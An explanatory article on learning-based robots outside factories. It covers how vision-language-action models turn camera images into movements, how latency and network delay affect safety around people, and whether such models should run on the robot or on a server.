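# Robots outside factories: whether they need fast, on-board models, and how their safety can be shown

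## What changes when a robot leaves the factory

For about sixty years, the typical working robot has been an arm bolted to a factory floor, repeating movements that an engineer programmed in advance. A newer kind of robot takes its movements from a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules somebody wrote. Its makers want it to work in homes, shops, streets and hospitals. Some of these robots are humanoids, with two arms and usually two legs. Others are mobile manipulators, which are arms on wheeled bases, or simple wheeled boxes that deliver groceries. Driverless cars are also robots of this kind, and they have the longest record of operating among the public.

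A robot's shape matters less than where it works. Agility Robotics (2026) reports that its humanoid, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic crates) at a Georgia warehouse of the logistics company GXO, under an agreement that began in June 2024. Digit's job there is repetitive, and an employer decides who comes near it. There is no such control in a family kitchen, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that difference.

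### How a factory robot stays safe

An industrial arm can be strong and fast enough to kill, and the traditional kind cannot distinguish a person from the parts it handles. Engineers make it safe by controlling its surroundings. The arm does a fixed task, so they can work out in advance every point it will reach. The parts arrive with a known shape, weight and position. A fence keeps out everyone except a few trained people. If something still goes wrong, the arm stops, and because its base is bolted down, it is then close to harmless.

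The devices that enforce this are simple. Microsoft's *5.1 Robot Safety Basics*, guidance for people who work around robots, covers barrier guards, pressure mats, laser scanners and light curtains (rows of beams that trip a switch when something breaks them). A risk assessment, a written study of what could hurt whom, determines which of them a robot needs. For gates with a key, the guidance requires a physical link between the lock and the hazard's energy source, so that the key comes out only once the hazard is under control. A worker who holds the key can then enter without relying on software.

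This arrangement does not depend on recognising anything. A light curtain reacts the same way to a hand, a broom or a falling box, which makes it easy to test. Its weakness is that people sometimes have good reason to be inside the fence, and many accidents with industrial robots happen then, during programming, maintenance or repair.

### A hot pan and a child

Suppose someone asks a home robot to carry a frying pan of hot oil from the hob to the far counter. When the robot is halfway across the kitchen, a three-year-old walks in.

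A home robot has no fence around it, and adding one would defeat its purpose, since people are within its reach for much of the day. Its task is only loosely fixed, because its path depends on where the chairs are that day and no engineer has seen the kitchen it works in. A child in the home has had no training and may well grab the robot's arm.

The pan is a harder problem than any of these. A factory engineer would record its shape and weight, but the danger depends mostly on whether it is hot and what is in it. Hello Robot's *Robot Safety Guide*, for buyers of its Stretch mobile manipulator, warns that a knife, a heavy object or breakable glass in the gripper can make the robot very dangerous, and that the robot could turn the knob of a gas stove and release gas. Limiting the arm's speed or force would not prevent a gas leak, because turning a knob takes very little of either.

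Stopping can also be unsafe outside a factory. If a kitchen robot freezes while holding a pan of hot oil above a small child, the oil stays above the child, and a two-legged robot falls over if it cuts its motor power. The kitchen robot should instead lift the pan out of reach, back away, or put the pan back on the hob. To choose among these, it needs some ability to recognize what a pan of oil is and predict what a child might do next.

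Different factory assumptions fail on hospital wards and on streets. A hospital can train its nurses, commission a risk assessment and keep robots out of certain corridors, but it cannot train confused patients or visitors. A robot that stops in a doorway may also block a bed on its way to surgery. A street has kerbs, signals and traffic laws that designers can use, but anyone may enter it, and a vehicle that stops suddenly on a crossing can endanger the traffic behind it.

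Makers try to recreate some of the factory's safety conditions in the home. NEO, a home humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, explains this design as protection for children and pets. Owners can also mark "no go" zones in the home, which the software keeps the robot from entering, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. 1X avoids the problem of the hot pan by having NEO's software block all cooking at first, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania. This restores the assumption that the robot handles only known, harmless objects, but it also limits what the robot can do.

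### From camera image to motor current

The robots discussed here mostly run on, or are moving towards, a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail π0, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, using an example in which it controls a robot with two arms and three cameras.

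When the robot is told to move the pan, an image encoder with about 400 million parameters (the numbers set during training) turns each camera picture into 256 tokens, which are lists of numbers that each summarise some visual content. Three cameras give 768 tokens, and the instruction adds about 32 more. These roughly 800 tokens go into a language model with 2 billion parameters. It is the same kind of network that powers a chatbot, but here it relates the words to the picture, linking "the pan" to the right region of the image.

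A third network, the action expert, has about 300 million parameters. It starts with random numbers and, using what the language model has computed, refines them in ten passes into a usable sequence of movements. Each movement in this example consists of 14 numbers, one for each way the two arms and their grippers can move. Some other VLAs, such as OpenVLA, have no separate action expert. Their language model produces each movement one token at a time, as a chatbot produces a sentence.

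Each run of the model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. In π0, a chunk holds 50 actions. The robot need not carry out all of them. The execution horizon is the number it performs before switching to a newer chunk. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how delay affects such models, gives an example in which the model predicts ten actions and the robot executes five, then replaces the rest with a new prediction. A long horizon makes motion smoother and requires fewer runs of the model, but the robot spends longer acting on an old camera image.

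How much longer depends on latency, the time from capturing an observation to having the action computed from it. Jiang and colleagues model it as the computing time of every component plus the time to move data between them, including over any network. Wen and colleagues use illustrative figures of 100 milliseconds for latency and 50 for each action. Suppose the child appears in the doorway just after the camera has taken a picture, and the robot waits for each computation to finish before it moves. The model takes 100 ms to compute a chunk from the picture without the child, and the robot spends 250 ms executing five actions from that chunk. The robot then takes a new picture, and the next computation takes another 100 ms. The first movement that responds to the child therefore begins 450 ms after the child appeared, by which time a child walking at one metre per second has covered almost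 half a metre. Engineers can shorten this delay by computing the next chunk while the robot is still moving.

The last step is carried out by the motor controller, a small program that reads the position of each joint, compares it with the target in the current action, and adjusts the electric current in the motor. This repeated cycle of sensing, computing and moving is called a control loop, and its rate is given in hertz, or cycles per second. A robot runs a stack of these loops, in which the slower loops set targets for the faster ones.

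| Layer | What it produces | Typical rate | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (in some robots) | The next step of a long task | Once in several seconds | Robot or server |
| VLA | An action chunk | A few to a few tens of runs per second | Robot or server |
| Execution of the chunk | The next action in the sequence | About 20 per second in Wen and colleagues' example | Robot |
| Motor controller | Current for each motor | Several hundred to a few thousand per second | Robot |

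These rates vary a good deal between designs. For the VLA, Jiang and colleagues treat 10 Hz as acceptable and 100 Hz as high performance, based on ordinary cameras, which take 24 to 60 pictures a second. They report that a well-tuned version of π0 takes 36.8 ms per run with three cameras on a powerful desktop graphics card, or about 27 runs a second. Planning can be far slower. In January 2026, 1X presented a model that generates a short video of the task and then converts it into movements. Smartmania reports that the model needs twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of motion. Some designs split the VLA itself, running a small action expert in a fast loop and the large language model in a slower one.

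The motor controller stays on the robot because running it over a network would add delay. In the simplest textbook case, a joint moves back towards its target at a speed of *k* times its error, and the controller measures that error τ seconds late. The joint settles only if *k*τ is less than π/2, roughly 1.57. Beyond that limit, each correction arrives after the error has changed sign, and the joint swings more and more widely. With a delay of 1 ms, *k* can be as high as about 1,570 per second. With a delay of 50 ms, the limit is about 31, and a joint that corrects itself so gently would struggle to keep a pan level if somebody bumped the arm. Wi-Fi commonly adds several milliseconds of delay, the amount varies from moment to moment, and the connection sometimes drops.

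Moving the motor-control layer off the robot would gain little, since its arithmetic is light enough for a cheap chip. In factories the controller often sits in a cabinet beside the arm, connected by a short cable, but a robot that moves about has to carry its controller. The dispute over where a robot's computing should happen is therefore about the larger networks above that layer.

### What is on sale and at work in late 2026

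Driverless cars are the furthest along. Robotaxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities with nobody at the wheel. Wheeled delivery robots have carried meals and parcels along pavements and across university campuses for years, usually at about walking pace. Neither has to handle objects the way a home robot must, so their records are more relevant to moving safely among people than to tasks such as carrying a hot pan.

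Home humanoids are much newer, and the publicity overstates how far deliveries have progressed. 1X's NEO went on pre-order in October 2025 at $20,000 or, as Merritt (2026) reported in Fortune, $499 a month with a six-month commitment. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year, and that the first year's output had sold out in five days. Smartmania notes, however, that the reservations rest on refundable deposits of $200. The robots produced in April went to the company's own laboratory and to internal home testing, with the first customer shipments "planned for 2026". Smartmania also reports that employees are trying early units at home and that some American customers expect theirs before the end of the year. An article in Компьютерра dated 25 October has a headline that translates as "Humanoids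 have finally come to flats", but the article describes pre-orders and a delivery plan. It is unclear whether any paying household had a NEO by then.

It is also unclear how much a NEO can do alone. Компьютерра recounts that when a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with one in 2025, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it as it loaded a dishwasher, folded a sweater and fetched water from a fridge. That test is a year old, and 1X has shown newer models since. But the abilities 1X promises from the first day are still modest: opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off lights. The owner can book a remote operator for chores the robot has not learned.

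A Chinese competitor, PrimeBOT, appears to have reached buyers first. It began delivering its Q1 and T1 personal robots in seven cities on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), according to *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The company says it built its 10,000th unit in early November, two weeks after its 5,000th. This production count doesn't show how many of the robots do useful work in homes.

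The wider market is growing quickly from a small base. The same article cites the research firm Smart Analytics Global, which estimates that AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 44 percent of the world total, and Unitree about 5,900. AgiBot's share implies that about 19,000 were shipped worldwide, to buyers of every kind. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households or industry.

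### Two questions

Robots that learn are therefore coming within reach of untrained people while the old reasons for trusting robots are ceasing to apply. Specialists disagree about what should replace those reasons, and their disagreements come down to two questions.

A robot's model can run on a computer inside the robot, on an edge server (a machine in the same building or at a nearby network site), or in a distant data centre. 1X says the on-board computer in its NEO robot can handle perception, reasoning and safety-critical functions without heavy use of the cloud. But Smartmania reports that NEO sometimes sends part of its sensor data to company servers to complete a task autonomously, so a robot with a capable on-board computer may still rely on a network.

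The other question is what makes the robot safe without a fence around it. Possible answers include simple hardware that limits the robot whatever the model commands, a model that recognises danger, a person who can step in, and keeping the robot out of kitchens until there is better evidence. The two questions overlap, because a robot that detects the child too late cannot avoid her. But speed alone would not make the robot safe, since a model that responds within 50 milliseconds may still handle a pan of hot oil exactly as it would a pan of cold water.

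## The case for running the model on the robot

A robot that computes its movements over a network stops working when the network fails. People who want the whole VLA on the robot base their case on this, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and the American humanoid maker Figure have built products to avoid the problem.

Google DeepMind released its first VLA for on-board use, Gemini Robotics On-Device, in June 2025. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, argued that a model that needs no data network helps wherever delay matters and "ensures robustness in environments with intermittent or zero connectivity". When a second version followed on 30 July 2026, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, again argued that many applications have to work "without network latency or internet connectivity". *Helix*, Figure's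 2025 account of its own VLA, describes the model as ready for customers immediately because it "runs entirely onboard embedded low-power-consumption GPUs" (graphics processors that a robot's battery can power).

Developers adapt Google's on-board model to their own robots. The 2025 version could learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations. After such training, it succeeded in about 68 percent of attempts at seven fiddly tasks, such as zipping a lunch box and pouring salad dressing, compared with 80 percent for Google's larger flagship model and about 53 percent for the best earlier on-board model. The 2026 version can adapt to a new robot body, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the maker's summary of the model's uses and limits, reports success rates of 53 and 76 percent on two unfamiliar robots with the most training data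 tried, compared with 7 and 33 percent for the first version.

Those are large gains, but a robot that fails a quarter of the time is not ready to handle a hot pan. Google DeepMind also reports that the model copes less well with tasks unlike its training and with robots that have many joints. The company tested it mainly on two-armed robots standing in one place, so its assessment does not cover the risks of moving robots. The larger Gemini Robotics 2 can control a walking humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced that model's successor on 10 November, but the successor had no on-board counterpart later that month. Google DeepMind was still offering the July model, to selected testers only, on its product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*.

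Figure's Helix runs on the company's own robots as two networks, each with its own onboard processor. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the camera images and the instruction seven to nine times a second and condenses the result into a list of numbers. A much smaller network, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with fresh camera images and issues upper-body movements 200 times a second. Because the small network works from a slightly old interpretation of the scene, Figure trained the two with a matching time gap. *Introducing Helix 02*, which Figure published in January 2026, describes the addition of a third network that balances the whole body 1,000 times a second. Figure does not state where Helix 02 runs, and all these numbers are the company's own.

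### What a network cannot promise

The argument from speed is strong for Helix's small networks. The balance network acts 1,000 times a second, so it has one millisecond for each command, and the network that moves the arms has five. Wi-Fi delay alone can use up either allowance, so both networks belong on the robot, like the motor controller, and they need little computing power. The large model has between 110 and 140 milliseconds per cycle, which a good connection could meet, so speed alone does not determine whether it should run on the robot.

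Lost connections are a better argument for carrying the large model too. A robot that works in action chunks can ride out a short gap, because it still has movements in hand. Waseem and Hassan (2026), in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, calculated how long such a reserve lasts if the robot requests its next chunk when about half of the current one remains:

time available = actions still in the queue × time per action

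At 20 actions a second, each action takes 50 milliseconds. SmolVLA, a small open model, executes chunks of 50 actions and has 24 left when the next chunk is requested, which gives 1.2 seconds. In the same study, π0.5, the successor to π0, executes ten actions per chunk and has four left, which gives 0.2 seconds. All computing and any trip over a network must fit into that time.

A robot whose main model runs on a server still needs an on-board fallback for when it loses its connection. A delivery robot that loses its signal in a lift can wait for it to return, even though the ride can easily last 30 seconds. A kitchen robot holding a pan needs a program on board that can put the pan down. In a cellar, a field without coverage or a building after an earthquake, the robot may have no connection for hours, and a fallback that only stops the robot will not finish the job. For those uses, the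 case for an on-board VLA is close to conclusive.

If a hospital's twenty robots depend on a shared server, they all lose their model at once when it fails, whereas on-board computers mostly break one at a time. This advantage is limited to broken hardware and lost connections. If every robot carries the same version of a defective model, they can all still go wrong in the same way.

### What runs on board now

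Until recently, it was hard to judge how practical on-board models were, since most developers published success rates but not timings on robot hardware. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs in October 2026 on two computers small enough for a robot. One was NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, which draws 40 to 130 watts, and the other was an AMD processor with a similar power draw. One model could produce actions in two ways, so there were 19 set-ups in all.

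On the Jetson, one run took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, and on the AMD machine between 114 milliseconds and 17.9 seconds. Xu and colleagues counted a model as keeping up if it produced at least 20 actions a second, the rate at which a simulated robot used them. Ten of the 19 set-ups kept up on the Jetson and nine on the AMD machine. The test is lenient because a slow model can pass by producing long chunks of actions, which leaves the robot acting on older pictures.

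The number of parameters explained at most 15 percent of the variation in how long models took. GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's model for humanoids, has 3.1 billion parameters and needed about 119 milliseconds, while VLA-0 has 3.8 billion and took 53 times as long. Like OpenVLA, VLA-0 produces its movements one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the language model. Its 208 tokens, at roughly 30 milliseconds each, take more than six seconds. GR00T instead refines a whole chunk of movements together in a few passes. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they act are slow for the same reason as VLA-0, and spent about 91 percent of their time on the reasoning.

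A much smaller model can run on older hardware. In *LiteVLA-Edge*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a VLA with 256 million parameters on a computer from NVIDIA's earlier Jetson Orin family. The model took 150.5 milliseconds to turn an image into a command, or about 6.6 runs a second, and the time hardly varied over 300 runs. The paper names two different Orin computers, so the exact hardware is uncertain. The model outputs only a speed and a turning rate, whereas the two-armed π0 robot needs 14 numbers per action. The result shows that a language-guided model can respond at this rate on a small computer, but Williams and colleagues did not measure how well it performs tasks.

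Developers use such hardware because robots run on batteries. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared robots with a 500 watt-hour battery and found that a powerful desktop card, the RTX 4090, could cut battery life to a sixth of what a Jetson Orin allowed, including the power used by the motors. The desktop card can draw 450 watts, which alone would empty that battery in little over an hour. This is a good reason to put a small computer rather than a large one on the robot, but not a reason to avoid a server, which has its own power supply.

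### How engineers make a model fit

The model runs more slowly on the small computer. Yang and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds for one run of π0.5 in its ordinary form on the Orin, against 76 milliseconds on the desktop card. Much of the gap comes from memory. The processor has to read the network's parameters from memory each time it produces a token or refines a chunk, and robot computers read memory slowly. A model with 4 billion parameters, stored in the usual 16 bits each, takes up 8 gigabytes. The Jetson Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 29 milliseconds, even if the arithmetic takes no time.

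Engineers can shorten this reading time by using fewer parameters, as LiteVLA-Edge does, or by storing each one less precisely. At 4 bits each, the same 4 billion parameters occupy 2 gigabytes and take about 7 milliseconds to read. This rounding slightly changes the robot's movements. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, tested GR00T N1.7 on simulated tabletop tasks and recorded 196 successes in 200 attempts with 16-bit numbers and 190 with 4-bit numbers, a difference that chance could explain. They also ran BitVLA, whose main parameters each have one of three values (minus one, zero or one), on a Jetson with 8 gigabytes of memory, and it completed all 200 attempts. These tasks are easy for current models, so the results are weak evidence of how rounding affects performance on harder tasks.

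Another saving comes from not repeating work. The camera picture stays the same through all of a model's refinement passes, so the program can process it once, keep the result in memory (a cache) and reuse it for every pass. If processing the picture takes time *P*, each pass takes *E*, and there are *T* passes, then

time with the cache ≈ *P* + *T* × *E*

time without it ≈ *T* × (*P* + *E*)

For GR00T N1.7 on a modest desktop graphics card, Nguyen and colleagues estimated *P* at 32.6 milliseconds and *E* at 5.8. By the formula, four passes take about 56 milliseconds with the cache and 154 without. A single pass would take about 38 milliseconds. Success stayed between 95 and 99 percent as the team varied the number of passes from one to 16, again on simulated tasks.

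Software can also arrange the same calculations more efficiently. Compilation turns a model's program into fewer, larger operations for the graphics processor, and a specialised runtime replaces the general-purpose program with one written for that kind of model. Xu and colleagues added such changes one at a time on the Jetson Thor:

| Change | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run before any change | 318 ms | 119 ms |
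| Compilation | 2.5 times faster | 1.02 times faster |
| Specialised runtime | 1.8 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Lower-precision numbers | 1.6 times faster | 1.8 times faster |
| Time per run after all three | 44 ms | 46 ms |

At 44 milliseconds, π0.5 could run more than 20 times a second on a computer that fits inside a robot. But the fastest combination existed for only two of the 18 models, and only on NVIDIA's machine. Gains on one processor may not carry over to another. Waseem and Hassan found that compiling part of GR00T made it faster on a data-centre processor but slower on the Jetson Thor. They class compilation as neutral for accuracy, and rounding and fewer passes as risks that need testing on real tasks. But Xu and colleagues saw compilation change π0.5's movements and occasionally reverse a command to the gripper. A maker should therefore run its safety tests on the exact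 compressed and compiled version that it ships.

EagleVLA computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving. Because the last picture will be out of date by the time the robot starts that chunk, Yang and colleagues added a network of 40 million parameters, about 1 percent of the VLA. It takes the language model's summary of the last picture and the movements the robot is about to make, and predicts what the summary will be after those movements. The action expert plans from that prediction. The network also estimates how reliable its prediction is. While confidence is high, the program runs only the action expert, skipping the image encoder and the language model. When confidence falls, as it tends to during grasping and placing, the program processes a new picture.

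This method and better software raised π0.5's speed on a Jetson Orin from 0.7 to 10.3 action updates a second. A different VLA using the same method on the Orin folded clothes successfully in eight of ten trials on a real robot. There were seven successes with the desktop card, and none with a simpler way of overlapping computation and movement on the same Orin.

The higher rate is weaker evidence that the robot can react quickly to something unexpected. Yang and colleagues report an average reaction time of 97 milliseconds, but a run that includes a new picture takes 271. Their timings imply that only about one update in seven used a new picture, or one picture every two-thirds of a second. Between pictures, the robot relies on a forecast of what its own movements will do, and that forecast cannot include a child who has just walked in. This matters little when the robot is folding a shirt,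 but in the kitchen it would need a separate, faster way to detect people.

### Home video and intruders

A robot's cameras may record bedrooms, medicines and children. If its VLA runs on a server, the robot must keep sending out images while it works. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason for on-board computing, since some owners cannot or will not let such images leave the building. An owner can partly check that the images stay inside by switching off the internet connection and seeing whether the robot still works.

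That check cannot show what the robot sends once it reconnects. Makers have a strong motive to collect recordings because a robot's mistakes in real homes are valuable training data. Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*, a short analysis for investors, describes Figure as running Helix fully on board while also collecting data in homes and updating its robots over the internet. NEO also sends some sensor data to its maker, 1X. On-board computing makes it possible to keep video at home, but the maker's settings and contract determine whether it stays there.

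Running the model on the robot doesn't keep intruders out either. In 2025, security researchers reported flaws that could give an outsider full control of several Unitree robot models. The US government cited those findings in July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorizing new foreign-made mobile robots for sale. According to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026), the government also cited a case from early 2026 in which a researcher could access camera feeds, microphone audio and floor plans from thousands of household robots. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* puts the reported number of robots as high as 7,000.

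The government made these points in an argument about national security and American industry, so they are not a neutral survey of robot security. The cases still show that a robot can expose its owner no matter where its model runs. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, the FCC's definition covers networked robots whether their software runs "locally or remotely". On-board computing does remove the server that steers every robot, which would be an attractive target. But if the maker can still send updates to the whole fleet, an intruder who takes over the update system gains much the same power.

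### What the maker gives up

Suppose a maker learns that its newest model tilts pans when sunlight hits the camera. If the model runs on a server, engineers restore the previous version, and every robot uses it from its next request. If the model runs on 10,000 robots, each of them has to download a replacement, install it and restart. If 3 percent are switched off or out of range, 300 robots keep the fault, and the maker cannot tell whether their owners are about to cook with them.

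The maker also finds out about such faults later, because a robot that works offline sends no report when it nearly drops something. Google's caution with its first on-board model fits this concern. Parada wrote in 2025 that the company was limiting the release to trusted testers to learn how people used the model and how safe it was.

A robot without a connection may also lose some safety functions. For the 2025 model, Google handled semantic safety (recognising that an action is dangerous from the meaning of the objects and situation involved) through its Live API, an online service. For the 2026 model, Google DeepMind recommends pairing the VLA with a separate reasoning model for the same purpose. Google's own reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can detect that a person has come too close and bring the robot to a safe stop, but Google offers it through its online platforms. A developer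 using On-Device 2 in a cellar with no connection would need a local substitute.

Supporters of on-board models can reply that needing a network for maintenance is a much lighter demand than needing one for every movement. The maker can sign each update with a secret digital key, so that the robot installs only approved, unaltered software. The robot can keep its last working version and return to it without a download. It can also store a log of its camera images, commands and model version, which an investigator can read after an accident and the owner can choose to share. A stop button wired into the robot works without a network connection.

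Each of these measures has limits. A signature proves only where an update came from. A faulty model with a valid signature will still install on every robot, so a careful maker would send it to a few hundred robots first. A log helps only after the first accident. A stop button needs someone within reach who knows when to press it, and pressing it while the robot holds hot oil may be wrong. Still, updates are valuable enough that on the day the FCC blocked new foreign robots, it granted a waiver that lets robot models already on the market receive security fixes until at least January 2029.

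Withdrawing a faulty model version remains the hardest of these problems. A maker could give every version an expiry date, so that a robot that has not checked in for 30 days slows down or refuses risky tasks. This would limit how long a faulty version stays in use. But a robot on a remote farm, or in a disaster area where the network has been down for six weeks, would lose abilities because it could not reach its maker.

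## The case for running the model on a server

Keeping the model on a server makes it easy to withdraw a faulty version, but people who favour servers mostly cite speed and model size. A server's processor can be so much faster than a robot's that its answer arrives sooner, even after a trip over the network. A server can also hold a model too large for any robot to carry.

### Faster despite the trip

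Jiang and colleagues, researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, have worked out the speed argument in detail. Their program, VLA-Perf, calculates how fast a VLA could run on a given processor and network before anyone builds the system. It treats the model as a long list of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation the processor has to do arithmetic and read data from memory. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time:

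time for one operation = the larger of (calculations needed ÷ calculations per second) and (bytes to read ÷ bytes read per second)

VLA-Perf adds up these times for the whole model. If the model runs on a server, the program also adds the time to send the images there and the movements back:

time for one trip = base delay of the network + bytes sent ÷ bytes sent per second

Suppose a robot uses π0 on a B100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre processors, over a 5G mobile connection. Computing takes 3.2 milliseconds (ms), the base network delay is 10 ms in each direction, and sending the data takes about 4.6 ms, for a total of 27.8 ms. The same model takes 52.6 ms on the robot's own Jetson Thor, with no network delay. Much of the difference comes from memory, which the B100 can read about 30 times as fast as the Thor.

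| Processor | Connection | Calculated time for π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | None (on the robot) | 52.6 ms |
| RTX 4090 desktop card | Not counted | 31.1 ms |
| B100 | Not counted | 3.2 ms |
| B100 | WiFi 7 | 8.4 ms |
| B100 | Cable, then a data centre 10 ms away | 23.4 ms |
| B100 | 5G | 27.8 ms |
| B100 | 4G | 73.0 ms |
| B100 | 4G, then a data centre 100 ms away | 273.4 ms |

The B100 therefore stays faster as long as the network adds less than about 49 ms. A home could also benefit from a server with only a desktop card. By the same formula, WiFi 6 (an older standard) adds roughly 8 ms, so the server would respond in about 39 ms, and the video would stay in the building.

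A server can also start processing a new picture before its last answer reaches the robot. With a distant data centre reached over 4G, this raises the rate from 3.7 answers a second to 50.5. But each answer is still based on a picture that is 273 ms old, so, as with EagleVLA, the higher rate does not make the robot react faster.

### Ideal processors and steady networks

VLA-Perf assumes that every processor reaches its theoretical maximum speed on every operation. Jiang and colleagues found that a carefully tuned version of π0 on an RTX 4090 ran at 73 to 83 percent of the speed VLA-Perf calculated. Untuned software can fall much further short, as π0.5 did on the Thor before Xu and colleagues tuned it. Poor software slows servers too, so this error does not clearly favour either servers or on-board computers.

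The treatment of the network does favour the server. VLA-Perf gives each connection a fixed delay and a fixed capacity, so its networks never slow down or drop out. It also gives each robot a server to itself. *PhyAI* (2026) uses a fuller sum for the delay:

total delay = observing + transfer + queueing + computing + passing the movements to the controller

Running the model on board removes the part of the transfer time spent on the network. Sharing a server adds queueing time, which grows when several robots send requests at once.

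Results from real systems are more mixed than the calculations. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) gives times for a navigation model run on a remote server and on a Jetson Thor on the robot. The server took 196 ms on average and the Jetson took 204 ms, so the server was only 4 percent faster. The server's times also varied more, with occasional spikes, and the developers considered on-board computing more dependable for tasks such as tracking.

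A server in the same building does better. Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) compared four VLAs on a Thor with the same models on a local server reached over WiFi 7, in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*. The server was up to about three times as fast. They limited the Thor to 70 watts, a little over half its maximum, which would have widened the gap. A factory that controls its own WiFi would probably still get a real gain in average speed, but a robot on somebody else's network may get none.

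### Room for a larger model

The server's advantage grows with the size of the model. Jiang and colleagues put together larger versions of π0 on paper, using bigger image encoders, language models and action experts, and calculated how many times a second each could run:

| Parameters | Jetson Thor | B100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion (π0) | 19.0 | 314.4 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 73.6 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | 39.7 |
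| 81.3 billion | Does not fit | 9.6 |

At 9 billion parameters, the Thor falls well below the paper's acceptable minimum of 10 runs a second, while the B100 reaches seven times that rate. Adding memory makes a similar difference. A π0 that could look back over 1,000 earlier sets of camera images would need 768 ms per run on the Thor and 85 ms on the B100. A kitchen robot might need such a memory to know that somebody turned on the hob a minute ago.

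These calculations are about speed, and nobody has trained the larger versions to see whether they would be more skilful. Today's robot models are small. Adamopoulos and colleagues put typical VLAs at 1 to 5 billion parameters. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts most of the leading robot models between 5 and 14 billion, while the leading language models have trillions.

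NVIDIA's DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters, is the largest model in their range. It is a world action model, which, like 1X's model of January 2026, generates a video and converts it into movements. DreamZero needs two of NVIDIA's largest data-centre processors to run about seven times a second. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a Thor would run it less than once a second, so using this kind of model today requires a server.

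Chiam and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether robots would gain from much larger models, because robot data is scarce and expensive to collect. There is some evidence that size helps a robot understand what it sees. In *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026) gave two models a set of questions about pictures of robots at work. A model with 11 billion parameters answered 41 percent correctly, and one with 2 billion answered 28 percent correctly. The models came from different developers, so size was not the only difference, and the test did not involve controlling a robot.

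### Where π0.7 runs

π0.7, Physical Intelligence's newest model in these comparisons, is a common example of the server approach. Chiam and colleagues describe it as running on a single H100 located off the robot. The H100 is a data-centre processor one generation older than the B100. The company confirms the processor but does not say where it is located.

Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes three networks. One breaks a task into steps, a world model generates pictures of how the scene should look after each step, and the VLA moves the robot to match them. The announcement mentions no hardware, but the technical paper, also titled *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), gives sizes and timings. The VLA has about 5 billion parameters and runs on one H100. A run takes 38 ms in the simplest form and up to 127 ms when the model also uses past images and the world model's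 pictures. The world model has 14 billion parameters and takes 1.25 seconds to generate those pictures on four H100s. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, and requests new pictures when the step changes or after four seconds.

Ai and colleagues also trained the VLA to cope with delays of up to 240 ms on most of their robots. Even the slowest version would leave 113 ms of that for network delay. When they report the model's speed, they list the processors but don't say where they were. Since an H100 is made for servers and draws several hundred watts, the model almost certainly ran on a server rather than on the robot, but the server may have been in the same room.

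Physical Intelligence has also used distant servers. According to Modal (2026), a cloud company that sells the service, the robotics company tests models on real robots using processors in Modal's data centres, which adds 10 to 15 ms of network delay. To keep the delay that low, the two companies chose data centres near the robots and avoided the internet's usual transmission method, which holds back newer data while it resends a lost piece. Modal published this two weeks before π0.7 came out and does not name the model. It also describes a processor attached to each robot as Physical Intelligence's standard arrangement for local use. Running the model remotely evidently works well enough for a developer's tests, but an unsupervised robot in a customer's kitchen would have to meet a higher standard.

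### A slow planner and a fast local model

Most advocates of servers would still keep some control of movement on the robot. Chiam and colleagues expect a large planner in a data centre to process the scene and update its plan a few times a second, while a small action model on the robot turns the latest plan into movements hundreds of times a second. Figure's Helix divides the work in the same way but runs both models on board.

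In the kitchen, the planner might send an instruction to carry the pan to the far counter, and the local model would keep the pan level and steer round the chairs. If the next plan arrives half a second late, the local model keeps following the old one. The distance to the server also matters less for a planner, because the planner is slow anyway. Ahmad and colleagues ran their larger model for a Unitree humanoid at a nearby network site and in the cloud. An answer took 1,600 ms from the nearby site and 1,685 ms from the cloud. At the nearby site, generating the text took more than 85 percent of that time.

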